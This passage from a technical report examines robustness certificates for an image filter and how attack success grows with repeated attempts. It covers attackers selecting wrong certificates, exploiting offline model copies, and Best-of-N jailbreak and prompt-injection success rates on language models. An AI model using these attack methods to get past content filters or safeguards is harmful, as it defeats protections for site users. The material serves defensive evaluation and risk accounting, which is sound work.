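Suppose the site certifies uploads on arrival and publishes each radius so that other sites can judge how much to trust the label. An attacker who knows the base classifier can upload many pictures, estimate their true vote shares offline with far more than 100,000 copies each, and keep the pictures whose published radius is too large.

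Suppose a million pictures all have a true share of 0.99 and so a true radius of 1.163. At α = 0.001, Certify will typically report a radius of about 1.14, because its lower bound leaves a margin for sampling error. But up to about 1,000 of the reported radii will be too long, and the longest will be about 1.17. The attacker can show a user one of the pictures whose radius is too long and say that its certificate has 99.9% confidence. That figure was correct for each picture before Certify drew its noise, but it doesn't apply to a picture the attacker picked because its certificate was wrong.

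The union bound covers this case. If all Q certificates are true, the selected one is true no matter how the attacker selected it. The selected certificate is therefore false with probability at most Qα. To publish a million radii with a total risk of 0.001, the operator needs α = 10⁻⁹, which lowers the typical published radius in this example from 1.14 to about 1.13.

A radius reveals more than a label because it shows how close the vote was. With fresh noise, the attacker can use this only to find pictures near a boundary. The risk is much greater when the noise is fixed, because the attacker can also learn about the noise itself. A count over 100,000 copies can produce about 50,000 different radii, so each radius can reveal far more about the noise than a label could.

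### Guarantees for every input and guarantees on average

Certify and Predict limit the error at each input separately:

P(error at x) ≤ α, for every x,

where only the noise is random. A marginal guarantee limits the average over inputs from some distribution D, such as the site's ordinary uploads:

average of P(error at x) over x from D ≤ α.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 ordinary pictures always fails and the rest never do. The average error is 0.1%, which is also the chance that a random upload fails. But an attacker who knows the model can search offline for a picture that fails and succeed with the first query. If the 0.1% limit applied to every input, the attacker would have at most a 0.1% chance with that query. The conditional proof needs a bound that holds for whatever picture the attacker picks, and a marginal guarantee doesn't provide one.

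Two papers from 2026 describe certificates that take much less computation but give only a marginal guarantee. Both use conformal methods, which limit the error rate on new inputs by using a calibration sample of ordinary inputs. The limit holds for any distribution, as long as the calibration inputs and the new ones come from the same one.

### A cheap test in place of the certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a quick test they call a proxy. In the standard version, it works as follows:

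1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled pictures from the same source as the clean pictures the system will receive.
2. Run the full certificate on each of them at the chosen radius r. Only pictures that fail can lead to a false approval.
3. Add one noise sample to each picture and record the classifier's score for the predicted label.
4. Choose the lowest score threshold at which the proxy would approve failing pictures rarely enough. For a tolerance of α, the permitted rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which leaves room for an attacker's alteration. With α = 5%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, it is 1.6%.
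5. After launch, find the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, then pass one more copy through the network and approve the picture if its score is above the threshold.

A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a picture even though an alteration has changed the label. The probability of a false approval, averaged over clean pictures, calibration sets and noise, is guaranteed to be at most α, even if an attacker makes the worst possible alteration of size r to every picture. The default α in the experiments is 5%.

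On ImageNet with r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and an ordinary convolutional network, the results were:

| Method | Network passes per picture | Pictures approved |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Proxy, with the full certificate if the proxy rejects | 829 | 72.4% |

The proxy alone reduced computation by a factor of 39, and the combination by 2.4. The combination includes the proxy's false approvals. This partly explains why it approved more pictures than the full certificate, and it means that the combination's guarantee is also only an average. The savings shrink at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy alone approved 29.0% of pictures, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate, and the combination was only 1.3 times faster. At 0.75, calibration failed and the proxy approved nothing.

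The protection against alterations held up when Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images within radii from 0.06 to 0.5. The average rate of false approvals was at most 0.69%. But those images came from the standard test set, and the guarantee assumes that "the adversary is not in control of data distribution", so the attacker may choose how to alter an image but not which image to alter.

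On the photo site, the attacker chooses both. If 1% of uploads are prohibited pictures, a 5% limit on false approvals across all uploads would hold even if the proxy failed on every prohibited one. Calibrating on prohibited pictures alone would be better, but the attacker could still choose the kinds on which the proxy fails most often. In the published results for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, 12.4% of the deer pictures that the proxy approved would have failed the full certificate, compared with 3.8% of the ships. Among pictures with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, about 10–11% would have failed, compared with 0.1% of the tenth of pictures with the highest scores.

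Retries make the problem worse because the proxy draws one new noise sample for each query. If an altered picture already has the wrong label and has a 3% chance of approval per upload, it has a 95% chance of getting through within 100 uploads.

Lowering α to cover many queries isn't practical either. The calibration set needs at least about 1/(permitted rate) pictures. At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this is 62 pictures for a tolerance of 5%, about 6,000 for 0.1%, and about 40 trillion for 10⁻¹². Certify can reach 10⁻¹² with four or five times the usual number of noisy copies. Even with a calibration set that large, the result would still be an average.

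### A network that predicts the radius

*RRISE* describes a method that removes sampling from deployment. The method runs the base classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each training picture and trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the resulting vote shares from the clean picture. A new picture needs only one pass through the surrogate, which outputs the label and an estimate q of the top label's share.

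Because q may be too high, the method subtracts a safety offset, δ. Its developers set δ by comparing the surrogate's predictions with sampled lower bounds on a held-out calibration set. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), and the picture gets a certificate only if q − δ is above one half. The guarantee is that, for a new picture drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration pictures,

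P(true top share ≥ q − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

Here β allows for sampling error in the lower bounds, and γ allows for pictures on which the surrogate overestimates the share by more than δ. In the main experiments β was 0.001 and γ was 0.249, so the permitted failure rate was 25% of all pictures. If only half of the pictures received a certificate, the guarantee would allow half of those certificates to be false.

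The method saves a lot of computation by replacing 10,000 passes with one. On four image datasets, these savings made up for the computation spent on preparation after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries when compared with ordinary sampling, and after about 165,000 to 425,000 when compared with methods that stop sampling early. The paper reports that certified accuracy, the share of all test pictures that are both correctly labelled and certified, was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling's, with both set to a 25% failure level.

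The accuracy figure is doubtful, because it doesn't change when the developers make the calibration stricter. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the results were:

| Permitted failure rate | Offset δ | Highest possible q − δ | Reported certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 33.91% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 33.91% |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 33.91% |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 33.91% |

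At failure rates of 5% and 1%, no picture can have a bound above one half, so the certified accuracy should be zero by the paper's definition. The constant figure suggests that the calculation left out the offset, possibly at 25% as well. Either way, the method can't certify anything on this dataset even at a failure rate of 5%, which is fifty times the usual α.

The surrogate is even easier than the proxy to attack with chosen inputs. It is an ordinary network that processes the picture without added noise, so the attacker can search for a small alteration that makes it give a wrong answer with high confidence. The altered picture doesn't come from the calibration distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. A successful alteration would also work on every upload, since the surrogate always gives the same answer to the same picture.

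The guarantee could still apply to a list of clean pictures that the operator certifies in advance, while running Predict on the uploads. But it is practical for the operator to run Certify on that list, and a failure rate near 25% would defeat the list's purpose.

### Uses for an average guarantee

Neither paper presents its method as protection against someone who can choose any input. *RRISE* describes its method as meant for repeated certification with a fixed classifier in a fixed domain, and warns that it may need recalibration if the inputs change. Zargarbashi and colleagues say their method suits cases where a limited rate of mistakes is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness and "high-throughput content pipelines". The photo site is a content pipeline, but its uploaders include people trying to get prohibited pictures published.

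When nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures, an average can be what the operator wants. Suppose the site wants to know what share of its ten million archived photographs have stable labels, or whether a new base classifier is less robust than the old one. The pictures already exist, and a few false approvals spread across the archive would hardly change the result. Using 51 network passes per picture instead of 2,000 would save about 19 billion passes.

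The upload filter could also use the proxy to save computation, by immediately refusing any picture the proxy rejects and running Certify, with fresh noise, only on the rest. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the reverse, running the full certificate when the proxy rejects a picture. With the filter's version, every published picture would have a full certificate, and the bound Qα would hold against an adaptive attacker. However, the filter would refuse some harmless pictures that Certify would have accepted, possibly many at a radius of 0.5.

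## Failure rates when an attacker keeps trying

A smoothing certificate describes which pictures an attacker can't make the filter mislabel. Language models need a different kind of guarantee, because the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Researchers have started to certify limits on how often a model fails on a given prompt or on prompts from a given source. An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed than such a limit seems to suggest, and how much more likely depends on how the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt.

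### Certifying a failure rate

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They sample n answers, have a classifier or a human moderator label each one, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from the count, the same type of bound that Certify uses. If none of the answers is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to

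1 − 0.025^(1/n).

About 3,700 harmless answers in a row therefore certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

An attacker who samples that prompt N times gets at least one harmful answer with probability up to 1 − 0.999^N, by the formula for independent errors. That bound is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 97.5% after 3,700. The interval's upper end is the failure rate at which n harmless answers in a row would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring, so an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did could succeed 97.5% of the time without contradicting the certificate.

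To keep the total risk over N attempts below τ, the tester has to certify a failure rate of about τ/N, which takes about 3.7N/τ harmless answers and no harmful ones. For 1,000 attempts and a total risk of 1%, that is about 370,000 answers to a single prompt. This number grows in proportion to the attacker's budget, whereas in a smoothing certificate it grows with the logarithm of the budget. The growth is slower with smoothing because Predict takes a vote, so the filter's operator can calculate its error rate from the vote share instead of observing a billion predictions. A model that returns one sampled answer takes no vote, so the tester has to measure its failure rate directly.

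Sampling also gives a lower limit of zero whenever it finds no failures. Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a lower limit that is above zero and holds with certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true failure rate can't be lower than that sum. If the lower limit were 1 in 10,000, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have at least a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

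*BEAVER* (2025) certifies risk over a distribution of prompts. It draws 300 prompts at random for each task, and a deterministic verifier decides whether each one is risky by a set threshold. For each of the five models tested, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy task were risky, with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 can show that a model is often unsafe but is too small to show that it is very safe, because even if none of the 300 prompts had been risky, up to 1.2% of the distribution could still have been.

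### The same average with opposite results

Like the marginal guarantees for pictures, an average over prompts doesn't show how the failures are spread. Take two sets of 1,000 prompts. In the first set, every prompt fails with probability 0.001 on each attempt. In the second, one prompt always fails and the other 999 never do. A tester who picks prompts at random and tries each once will measure a failure rate of 0.1% for both sets. But the share of prompts that fail at least once is very different if the attacker keeps trying each of them:

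| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails at rate 0.001 | One prompt always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

Which set is safer depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs an answer to one particular prompt is almost certain to get it from the first set within 10,000 attempts, but will almost certainly never get it from the second. Someone who will accept any failure and knows the weak prompt needs only one attempt on the second set. An attacker who draws a new prompt at random for every attempt has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts on either set.

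The average failure rate p does limit the attacker's chance of success in one case. If the attacker tries a randomly chosen prompt N times, the chance is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, and it equals this limit only if all prompts have the same failure rate. Any variation between prompts lowers the chance, because further attempts soon add little on prompts with high rates. The chance can be as low as p, as in the second set. An operator who knows only p can't tell where in this range the system lies.

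### Power-law growth

Real models lie between these extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model complies with a harmful request if the attacker keeps submitting random variations of it. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both, but researchers still study how success depends on the number of attempts. In these tests, the relationship looked like a power law over many orders of magnitude, with each tenfold increase in attempts reducing the share of requests still refused by roughly the same factor.

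These results show how success accumulates over repeated attempts when nothing limits the failure rate at each input. They are not examples of certificates failing, because no certificate covered the attacks on these models. A true certificate limits the filter's failure rate at each input, so retries well within the radius add almost no risk. That limit doesn't apply to pictures altered by more than the certified radius, and success on them could well grow as it did in these experiments.

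A power law is surprising at first, because if a request succeeds with probability θ on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially and so eventually faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the 159 requests in Hughes and colleagues' data and found that each one followed an exponential curve and only the average followed a power law.

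The shape of the average curve depends on how many requests have very low success rates. After N attempts, almost every request with a rate well above 1/N has succeeded at least once, and most of those left have rates below about 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the curve follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of success rates θ near zero is proportional to θ^(a−1). They explain that the curve for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the budget, leaving no extremely resistant requests to slow the rise.

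The Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, has the required shape near zero. Its density is

θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average success rate is a/(a + b). To find the share of requests that resist all N attempts, multiply this density by (1 − θ)^N and integrate over θ. The extra factor only changes b to b + N in the integral, so the result is

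B(a, b + N)/B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−a), and therefore

success after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] N^(−a).

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this formula and use it in a forecasting method called SABER. They tested it on 159 harmful requests with all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two automated judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to find the true curve. They then used SABER to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 of those results per request.

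In one combination, Best-of-N against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values were a = 0.37 and b = 2.14. The formula then gives the following success rates, compared with those for a model on which every request has the same average rate:

| Attempts per request | Rates vary as fitted | Every request has the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 77% | over 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 90% | practically 100% |
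| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

The measured figure after 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. Extrapolating from the average alone would have predicted near-certain success on every request within 100 attempts.

SABER's preferred version doesn't use b. It starts from S, the success rate measured after n attempts, and uses a only to extend the curve:

1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^a.

Over the 12 combinations, the prediction was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. That method fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed, when its true success rate could be as high as 3.6% by the same interval Nazeri and colleagues use.

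SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate. In the worst case it predicted that 82.5% of requests would succeed, when 88.6% did, so an operator relying on it would have expected 17.5% to fail rather than 11.4%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always succeed.

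The exponent a can matter more than the success rate on the first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better than Best-of-N on a single attempt, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts the two had succeeded on 75% and 93% of requests respectively. Their fitted exponents were 0.16 and 0.37. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small exponent means fast growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

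If some requests can never succeed, the curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues extend the formula to allow for this, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. An operator who assumes that the remaining requests are safe is guessing how the curve behaves beyond 100 attempts.

### Growth faster than a power law

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, an account of their work at Harvard's Kempner Institute, report that a strong attack can change the curve from polynomial to exponential growth. In their formula, the share of requests that still resist after N attempts is approximately

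C N^(−ν) e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. Without an attack, or with a weak one, μ is zero and the formula is an ordinary power law.

The exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000, so the probability of a safe answer is at most 0.999. Every request's chance of resisting N attempts then contains a factor of 0.999^N, which can be taken outside the average over requests. This factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and about 0.00005 after 10,000. A test that stops at 100 attempts could easily miss it, and a forecast based on that test would then be far too optimistic.

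The attack's strength relative to the model's safety training determines which curve applies. Halder and colleagues found that growth under attack stayed close to a power law for a stronger GPT model but departed from it substantially for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers another explanation for the exponential part. Any finite set of test requests has a hardest one. Once nearly all the others have succeeded, the average depends on that single request, and a single request always follows an exponential curve. Biroli tested this with random subsets of 400 requests and found that the change to an exponential curve came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the size of the test set. But this explanation may not apply to Halder and colleagues' results, because Biroli's model covers only attacks whose attempts are all drawn independently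 in the same way, which excludes the optimized attacks they used.

Biroli also argues that the exponent isn't constant even before this change. For one small model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000. Biroli instead proposes a roughly log-normal distribution of success rates, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. It has fewer extremely low rates than a Beta distribution, so success grows faster at large budgets. Biroli fitted both distributions to data from up to 100 attempts and compared their predictions with results from up to 10,000. Biroli's estimate of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models tested, while the Beta estimates were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

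This could explain why SABER's predictions tend to be too low. The evidence is limited, because Biroli studied open models with at most nine billion parameters, and most of the experiments used an attack that needs access to the model's internals. A cautious operator would treat a forecast from a fixed power law as a possible underestimate, particularly for budgets far beyond those tested.

All of these curves also depend on the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. On the same answers, one of Biroli's automated judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. A human review confirmed only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. False alarms accumulate over attempts just as real failures do. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost always report at least one success in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A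 tester can reduce this problem by having people check the flagged answers before counting a request as broken.

### Published figures for recent models

Some developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, with attack success rates for more than one number of attempts. The figures below are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat's report on the system card of February 2026. The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to compare models, except in the last two rows, which share a benchmark.

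| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
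| Opus 5, same test | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some cases must be much harder to break than others. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in the coding environment but failed more than three-quarters of the time with a graphical interface, and the added safeguards prevented only about a quarter of those failures.

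More recent results are better but harder to extrapolate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. (Anthropic has since released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.) Opus 5's attack success rate was 2.0% at 15 attempts. If each case has a fixed success rate per attempt and attempts are independent, the rate at 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 2% to 74%. It stays at 2% if attacks always succeed on 2% of cases and never on the rest. It reaches 74% if all cases are equally vulnerable and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.13%. A measurement at a single budget can't narrow this range. Measurements at one, 15 and 200 attempts on the same test would help much more.

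A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will meet, the 95% interval for the attack success rate would still extend up to 2.8%. But attackers don't choose scenarios at random, and they can invent attacks that the testers didn't try.

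Unlike a certificate, a measured curve covers only the attacks tested. An operator who had tested GPT-4.1-mini only with ADV-LLM would have measured a 75% success rate after 1,000 attempts. An attacker using Best-of-N would have reached 93% with the same number of attempts, so a limit on attempts based on the ADV-LLM curve would have allowed more successful attacks than the operator expected.

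## Query budgets, rate limits and accounting

The bounds for the upload filter take the query budget Q as given. To set it, the operator has to decide what counts as a query, work out how many an attacker could make, and enforce a limit. If the count is wrong, the security claim can fail even though every certificate is true.

### What to count

The error level α′ applies to one vote by Predict, so the operator should count votes on the server, just before the filter draws the noise. An album of 50 pictures counts as 50 queries. Blocked pictures and abstentions count too, because each one carried a risk of error. An upload whose connection drops before the answer arrives also counts, since the site may have published the picture anyway. A damaged file that the server rejects before drawing any noise does not count.

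Several other quantities are easy to confuse with this count:

| Quantity | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Retries with the same picture | Each is a full query, unless the filter returns a stored answer |
| Distinct pictures | The right count only if the filter stores its answers, and an attacker can make new ones by changing a single colour value |
| Repeated votes after an abstention | Each vote counts as a query, even if the user uploaded the picture once |
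| Noisy copies within one vote | They affect computing time and how often the filter abstains, but not the count |
| Accounts | They don't appear in the bound, but they affect how many queries one person can make |

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, draw a similar distinction for a different attack, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. They define a query budget, the total number of calls to the capable model, and a data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Earlier evaluations let the attacker submit each prompt only once, which made the two budgets equal and left out attackers who use spare queries to repeat the most useful prompts. The bound for the photo site must be calculated from the query budget.

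### Attempts on a copy of the model

A query counter on the server doesn't record what an attacker does elsewhere. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who obtain a proxy model, a stand-in for the target that they can attack offline. They can train the proxy on similar data, train it on answers collected from the target, or use an existing model. Only collecting answers requires queries to the target. MITRE notes that offline preparation is difficult to prevent. *Input threats*, from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends limits on access and volume, except where attackers can use the same model or a similar one.

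These uncounted attempts don't invalidate the bound mα + Qα′, which already assumes that the attacker knows the base classifier and submits the worst possible picture every time. Suppose an attacker has a perfect copy of the filter and a picture at the edge of the certified radius, where Predict returns "allowed" 0.04% of the time. After about 2,500 runs on the copy, the attacker will probably have seen an "allowed". But that result depended on noise drawn on the attacker's own machine. The site draws new noise when the attacker uploads the picture, so the chance of an "allowed" is still 0.04%.

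Offline attempts are dangerous when the failure comes from the picture itself rather than an unlucky noise draw. If the filter reuses fixed noise and the attacker has stolen it along with the model, the attacker can search offline for a picture that the filter misclassifies using those 100 noisy copies, and succeed with the first upload. The same is true of a false deterministic certificate, a weak spot in a method with only an average guarantee, and any picture altered by more than the certified radius. Limiting each user to 100 queries because known attacks need 2,000 gives no protection if the attacker can make the 2,000 queries on a copy of the model.

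Libon and colleagues do not count computation on the attacker's own machines. In their case study, they tested a defence that alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training. Deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers made a model trained on them significantly more accurate than the defence's original evaluation had reported, and it required no extra queries.

Similarly, limiting login attempts doesn't protect passwords once someone has stolen the site's password file. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore also requires sites to store passwords as salted hashes, the output of a deliberately slow one-way calculation, so that each offline guess takes the attacker some computation. A base classifier has no comparable protection, because anyone with a copy can run it as fast as their hardware allows.

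### From a rate limit to Q

A rate limit restricts queries per minute, while the security claim needs a total:

Q = rate × time × number of identities.

At 60 queries a minute, one account makes 1,000 queries in 17 minutes and about 31.5 million in a year. A thousand accounts make 31.5 billion. If each query has an error probability of at most α (or α′ if the filter uses Predict), the union bound gives these ceilings on the total failure probability:

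| Attacker | Queries | Ceiling at 10⁻³ | Ceiling at 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, 17 minutes | 1,000 | 100% | One in a billion |
| One account, one year | 31.5 million | No limit | 0.003% |
| 1,000 accounts, one year | 31.5 billion | No limit | 3.2% |

At the usual error level of 10⁻³ per query, no practical rate limit is strict enough. Even at one query a minute, a single account reaches 1,000 queries in less than 17 hours. At an error level of 10⁻¹² and one query a second, a year of queries from one account stays well within a total allowance of τ = 0.001, but a year of queries from a thousand accounts exceeds it. Covering all of them requires an error level of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query, which reduces the largest radius Certify can issue with 100,000 copies only from 3.45σ to 3.42σ.

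Because the operator loses so little by choosing a stricter level, they can set Q to the most queries the site's hardware can answer instead of guessing how many accounts an attacker controls. Predict with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per picture on 2019 hardware, so one such processor can answer at most 210 million queries a year, and a thousand can answer at most 210 billion. For τ = 0.001 and Q = 210 billion, α′ must be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and Predict then needs 88 of 100 votes.

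The operator can refuse fewer harmless pictures by keeping the usual 67 votes and claiming a smaller radius, as with retries. For the picture with R = 1.16, even 210 billion queries at a distance of 0.75 would add only about two in a trillion to the total risk. The operator has to recalculate Q when the site buys faster machines, but counting processors is much easier than finding out who is behind each account.

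The claim also needs a time period, because queries made at any steady rate eventually exceed any Q. If the operator resets the count each year and allows τ = 0.001 again, the risk over ten years can reach 1%. Replacing the base classifier adds another mα to the risk bound, because the operator has to certify all m prohibited pictures again.

### Limits on login attempts

Security engineers have limited repeated attempts for decades. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for online identity checks, sets a general limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator on one account. An authenticator is what the user logs in with, such as a password or a device that generates codes. After 100 failures, the site must disable the authenticator, and the user has to register it again. NIST says it chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against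 the trouble of recovering an account, and gives a six-digit code as an example.

Stricter limits apply to a PIN that unlocks a device, and to biometrics such as fingerprints and faces. After five failed biometric attempts, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before allowing each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable biometric login. The limits rise to 10 and 100 attempts if the system also checks for fakes, such as a photograph held up to the camera. The system's false match rate, the chance that it accepts a random other person, must be no higher than 1 in 10,000 for any demographic group.

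Multiplying each limit by the chance of success per attempt gives the total risk these rules permit, assuming that codes and PINs are random:

| Login method | Failures allowed | Chance per attempt | Chance at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Four-digit PIN on a device | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Biometric, no check for fakes | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
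| Biometric, with a check for fakes | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

This is the same calculation as Qα, with Q between 10 and 100. But NIST warns that the biometric false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation, and recommends testing that deliberate fakes succeed less than 7% of the time. If a fake had an independent 7% chance on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. NIST therefore allows biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator. A robustness certificate is stronger against deliberate attacks, because its error level applies to the worst image an attacker can find within the radius.

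The comparison fails in a more important way because the two limits apply to different accounts. A login limit applies to the account under attack, so the attacker can't get more guesses at it by registering new accounts. On the photo site, a per-account limit applies to the attacker's own accounts, and the attacker can register more of them to keep querying the same filter. Logins have the same problem if the attacker doesn't care which account to break into. With 100 guesses at a six-digit code on each of 10,000 accounts, the attacker can expect about one success.

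A login system can also detect when an attempt has failed, and NIST recommends clearing the count after a successful login, which usually means the real user has returned. The filter can't distinguish a failed attack from an ordinary upload. If it cleared its count whenever it published a picture, an attacker could reset the count by uploading a photograph of a sunset after every few attempts. NIST also requires the count of failed attempts to continue when a site sends a user a new code. That rule does carry over, so the photo site's operator should keep counting after a software restart or a change of random number generator.

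### Limits on forged packets

Cryptographers choose a tolerable probability of failure and calculate their limits from it. QUIC, a protocol for encrypted internet traffic, attaches a tag to each packet that only someone with the key can compute. TLS, an older protocol, closes the connection as soon as one tag is wrong, but QUIC ignores the bad packet and continues, so an attacker can try many forgeries. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard *Using TLS to Secure QUIC* therefore requires each side to count the packets that fail the check and close the connection if there are too many.

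For the cipher AES-128-GCM, the probability of a successful forgery in v attempts is at most about

v × l × 2⁻¹²¹,

where l is the packet length in blocks of 16 bytes. The standard's target is 2⁻⁵⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The largest packets have 4,096 blocks, which makes the bound 2⁻¹⁰⁹ per attempt and allows 2⁵² attempts, about 4.5 quadrillion. This is the photo site's calculation in reverse, with Q equal to τ/α.

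Another cipher, ChaCha20-Poly1305, has a limit of 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, and AES-128-CCM has a limit of only about three million. The bound on CCM's risk grows with the square of the total number of packets, genuine and forged, so doubling the traffic quadruples it. An operator can't assume that every security bound grows in proportion to the number of attempts, as the filter's does.

All of these limits apply to a connection as a whole, so an attacker gets a new allowance by opening a new connection, but not by changing keys partway through one. The target forgery probability for each connection is so small that if an attacker pushed a billion AES-128-GCM connections to their limit, the total probability of a forgery would still be only about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

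The photo site could copy this approach. With α = 2⁻¹⁰⁹, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies still certifies a radius of 3.17σ. But possible faults in the arithmetic or the noise source would make the claim as a whole far weaker.

Each QUIC connection has its own secret key, so learning something about one key doesn't help an attacker with the next. The photo site's filter lacks this advantage because every account faces the same base classifier. Within the certified radius, sharing a classifier doesn't matter as long as the noise is fresh. Beyond that radius, anything the attacker learns with one account is useful with all the others. The IETF's bound for GCM includes a term for the attacker's offline computation, though the analysis assumes that this term is small compared with the rest.

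### A ledger for failure probability

The operator can keep a ledger of the failure probability instead of fixing Q in advance. The ledger starts at τ. Before each vote, the filter subtracts that query's error level and doesn't answer if the remaining balance is too small.

The error levels don't have to be equal, and the operator can even set them in response to what has happened so far. Let αₜ be the amount charged for query t, set before the filter draws the noise for that query. Given everything that happened earlier, the probability of an error at query t is at most αₜ. The expected number of errors is therefore at most the expected sum of the charges, and the ledger never lets that sum exceed τ. So

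P(at least one error) ≤ τ,

whatever the attacker does. The filter could, for example, use a stricter error level for new accounts than for old ones.

Blocked and undecided uploads also have to count against the query budget. Otherwise, if an attacker has a picture at the edge of the radius, only one of about 2,500 attempts would count.

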